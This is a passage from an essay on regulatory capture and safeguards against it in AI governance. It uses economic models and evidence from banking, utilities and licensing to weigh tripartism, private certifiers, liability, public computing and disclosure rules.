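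No legislature is likely to offer officials bonuses on that scale. The model allows them, but the taxes that fund them harm the economy, so Congress also reduces the firm's stake. It can do this by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving. If a low-cost firm could then gain only $40 million by passing as a high-cost one, the necessary bonus would fall to $20 million. But the firm would also have less reason to cut its costs.

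Congress can also reduce the agency's discretion, which the model defines as how much the final decision depends on the agency's report. In the extreme case, Congress refuses to deal with any firm that claims high costs. The agency then has no information worth hiding, but the public loses the service whenever the firm's costs really are high.

For an AI regulator, the hidden evidence might be a test showing that a model is dangerous, and the stake might be the $100 million that a delayed release would cost. Shortening the delay would reduce both the temptation to hide the result and the protection. A law could instead hold back any model that exceeded a published score, regardless of what officials thought of it. This would leave less to bargain over after the test, but it would sometimes stop a safe model, and developers would lobby whoever set the score. Congress could also make favours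 more expensive. If job restrictions and disclosure rules raised the transfer cost from 1 to 4, the necessary reward would fall to $20 million without any change to the safety rule.

The model also suggests that rival interest groups may not cancel each other out. Laffont and Tirole add an environmental group that wants the firm to produce less because production pollutes. When Congress lacks proof of the firm's costs, it orders less output from a firm that appears to have high costs, so the group, like the firm, can gain from the agency's silence. Their pressures on the agency add up, and a better-organised environmental group can even increase the firm's profit, as long as Congress cannot do without the firm. Consumers want more output and gain from the truth, so they have no reason to pay for silence. By the same reasoning, a group that wants AI development to slow down might prefer an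 agency to keep quiet about a reassuring test result.

The model assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. If legislators are captured too, they may set the agency's rewards to encourage silence.

### Giving outsiders the regulator's information and powers

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that the conditions that build trust between regulators and companies also encourage capture and corruption. Regulators get better results when this trust exists, and it grows when the same inspectors visit the same firms for years and have wide discretion. A study of 96 Australian agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies or a single industry, when inspectors kept the same clients, and when many inspectors came from the industry.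 Agencies can rotate their staff and limit their discretion to prevent capture, but this also makes cooperation harder.

In an example from the political scientist John Scholz, a cooperative factory and a flexible inspector remove 100 tons of sulphur from the air at a cost to the factory of $2 million a year. If the inspector insists on the rulebook and the factory does the minimum, they remove only 75 tons, and the cost rises to $3 million. If the factory cheats a trusting inspector, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons.

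Some sympathy for the company can therefore help the public. Suppose an agency values mutual cooperation at 8, mutual hostility at 4, harsh treatment of a cooperative firm at 10 and leniency towards a cheat at 0. The firm also values mutual cooperation at 8 and mutual hostility at 4, but it values cheating a lenient agency at 10 and cooperating with a harsh one at 0. An agency that ignores the firm's interests will be tempted to treat a cooperative firm harshly. If it gives those interests a weight of 20 per cent, harshness is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as cooperation, and the temptation disappears. Above 40 per cent, leniency towards a cheat is worth more than mutual hostility, and the agency stops punishing cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite call the helpful kind of sympathy "efficient capture", although it would not be capture under a definition that requires harm to the public interest.

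Their remedy, tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It could punish a cheating company directly and expose an agency that ignored the cheating. In a workplace, for example, an elected union safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive the report, and could go to court if the inspector did nothing. American law already has something similar for fraud against the government. *Tripartism* (1991), the article on which the book's chapter is based, notes that after Congress strengthened citizens' right to sue under the False Claims Act, many private prosecutions followed, mostly of defence contractors.

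A company can also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that adding a guardian to watch each guardian would never end, so they would let groups compete for the position. Members of many groups would have access to the information, and a rival could accuse the current representative of selling out and take its place. *Tripartism* mentions one way to choose among groups, by giving every citizen a publicly funded voucher to assign to a group and favouring the groups that collect the most. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the plan still does not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough and is unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

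This objection is strong in AI, where Anthropic provided half the money for Public First Action, a group that wants stricter rules. If that group sat in on negotiations with OpenAI, the largest known beneficiary of its competitor Anthropic would be reading OpenAI's safety tests. A group with no company money might be unable to pay anyone who understood the tests. Some results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, would also be dangerous to share with many groups, which limits how contestable the position could be.

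*Tripartism* calls its own case "purely theoretical", but electricity regulation provides some evidence. Florida's publicly funded Office of Public Counsel represents customers when utilities set their rates. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that its settlements with utilities made up roughly 30 per cent of earnings reviews over three decades, but about three-quarters of the value of rate reductions. These figures show that a funded outsider with legal standing can be an important party to regulation, but they do not isolate the office's effect, because it may have settled the cases in which a reduction was already likely. A customer advocate has an easier task than an AI safety group, because everyone can see whether the price went down.

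### Private certifiers and competing regulators

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a smaller role for government officials. A public commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them and audited every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. The protection would not cover the developer's own use of the model, or apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later backed California's SB 813.

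Ball expects competition to stop certifiers from adding needless requirements. To stop them from competing to be lenient, he would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for careless clients. He also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

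Revoking a certifier's licence may be too severe a penalty for the commission to use. If one certifier covered the three largest developers and missed a fault in one, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, and they would lobby against it. The commission might find it easier to overlook the fault. Developers could also lobby for broader legal protection while the certifiers' duties stayed the same.

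*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each company to buy the services of one. In an earlier version of the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the regulators would compete on cost and methods but not on how far they achieve the public's goals. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market. *Regulatory Markets* accepts that such markets would not work in all circumstances.

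If disasters are rare, the government could not easily judge regulators by their results. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the careful regulator has about a 98 per cent chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a 90 per cent chance. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. Companies could also seek out lenient regulators, as banks did with rating agencies, even if a central fund paid the regulators.

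### Liability instead of permission

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this for some AI harms because it would give developers a financial reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Companies would also have no permanent regulator to win over, since different judges and juries hear different cases and a company does not know in advance who they will be.

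A developer cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. Weil would address this by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. This would help only if a smaller accident happened before the catastrophe.

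Ball also objects that most cases settle or end in dismissal, so they create few precedents, and that lawyers tend to sue the richest defendant instead of the most culpable one. He adds that, by most estimates, only about half of the compensation in American injury cases reaches the victims. He also thinks open-weight developers would in practice face strict liability under almost any standard, because a court could always find a safeguard that a closed developer would have used. Liability could thus disadvantage the same competitors that critics expect a licensing agency to shut out.

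Companies can also seek to change liability law. In 1957 Congress limited what nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident, because private companies would not build reactors without a limit. AI developers could ask for similar caps, or for immunity if they follow a standard they helped to write. They would benefit greatly, and future victims could not organise against these protections because they do not yet know who they are.

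### Public ownership and public computing

If the government trained and ran frontier models, no private shareholder would profit from weak safety rules. But officials would still want their projects to succeed, and the regulator would have to discipline another part of the government. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be punished for it.

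These findings raise a concern about enforcement, but they don't prove that public ownership is always worse. Governments may own the facilities that are oldest or hardest to run, and a fine on a public water utility falls on the customers it is meant to protect. A defence agency running an AI project could also use secrecy to hide the project's faults from outsiders. It would probably still buy chips and data centres from private companies, so those companies would keep much of their influence.

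Public computing is a smaller step. The government owns or rents computers and gives researchers time on them, but private developers still build their own models. This could help universities and evaluators study AI without relying on a company's free credits. It would not give them access to closed models or stop anyone from releasing a model, so it would support regulation without replacing it.

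Companies can gain influence over public AI research by donating the computing it uses. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of a national AI research resource in January 2024, and Nvidia and Microsoft contributed computing and other support worth tens of millions of dollars. Researchers may hesitate to criticise a donor if they depend on it for the next year's supply. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but building it depends on funding from the legislature.

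| Arrangement | Developer's obligation | Where capture could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Private certifiers | None; certification is optional and brings legal protection | Choice of certifier; reluctance to revoke a licence; scope of the protection |
| Competing licensed regulators | Must choose and pay one | Choice of regulator; how the government measures results |
| Strict liability | Pays for harm after it happens | Caps and exemptions in the law |
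| Public ownership | Government develops the models | Suppliers; officials who must police their own government |
| Public computing | None | Donated equipment; decisions about who may use it |

### Evidence on overlapping regulators and independent funding

The most convincing success comes from American banking. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings each supervisor gave the same banks.

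Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, which protects depositors against losses. States with especially lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The leniency seemed to reflect concern for the local economy and, to some extent, state supervisors' smaller resources. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it. State supervisors partly reversed the federal downgrades when they next examined the banks, so federal supervision limited the leniency but did not remove it.

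The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, is the clearest failure. It depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office from another federal regulator in March 2007. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue, according to a Senate investigation. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

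The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, also oversaw the bank. But the Office of Thrift Supervision resisted the FDIC's requests to take part in examinations and see more of the bank's records. Overlapping supervision worked better at state-chartered banks because each supervisor could inspect the banks directly. A state AI regulator that kept its authority under floor preemption would similarly need its own right to see a developer's tests, or it would know only what the developer and the federal agency chose to share.

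The failure also shows that a regulator's financial independence depends on whether firms can take their fees elsewhere, as well as on who pays. New York will charge large developers for its AI regulator's costs, but they cannot avoid the charge by choosing a different regulator, as Washington Mutual could have done. A developer might still threaten to withdraw its models from the state, or lobby the legislature to cut the regulator's budget. Competing private regulators would be much like the Office of Thrift Supervision, since each could lose a large client to a rival.

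### Cooling-off periods, published meetings and review dates

Evidence on the other common safeguards is weaker. Cooling-off periods make a future job less valuable as a favour, which raises what Laffont and Tirole call the transfer cost. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found in 2014 that stricter federal rules had modestly slowed the movement of senior congressional staff into lobbying. But Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after states restricted the jobs legislators could take after leaving office. Neither study measured whether public decisions improved. An AI agency could protect its recruitment by reserving the longest cooling-off periods for officials who can block a release or change a threshold.

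Since December 2014, European commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. These records show who had access, but not whether that access changed a decision. In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 required many federal commissions to deliberate in public, but some commissioners responded by voting in writing and leaving the real discussion to their staff. An AI regulator could avoid this by letting officials confer in private but publishing each outside contact, any documents companies supplied and the reasons for each decision.

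Fixed review dates are supposed to make legislators reconsider a rule that no longer serves the public. From 1976, many American states adopted "sunset" laws that required regular reviews of agencies and licensing boards. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported in 2015 that they could find only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers sometimes recommended ending a licensing requirement, but the licensed workers lobbied to keep it and usually won.

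Who gains from a review date depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing. If an AI safety law expires automatically, developers who dislike it need only delay its renewal, but if it stays in force, companies that benefit from an outdated threshold need only block a change. A legislature could require an independent body to propose new thresholds, which would take effect unless legislators voted them down by a set date. Companies would have to win a public vote in the legislature to stop a change, but they would also have a strong reason to influence appointments to that body.
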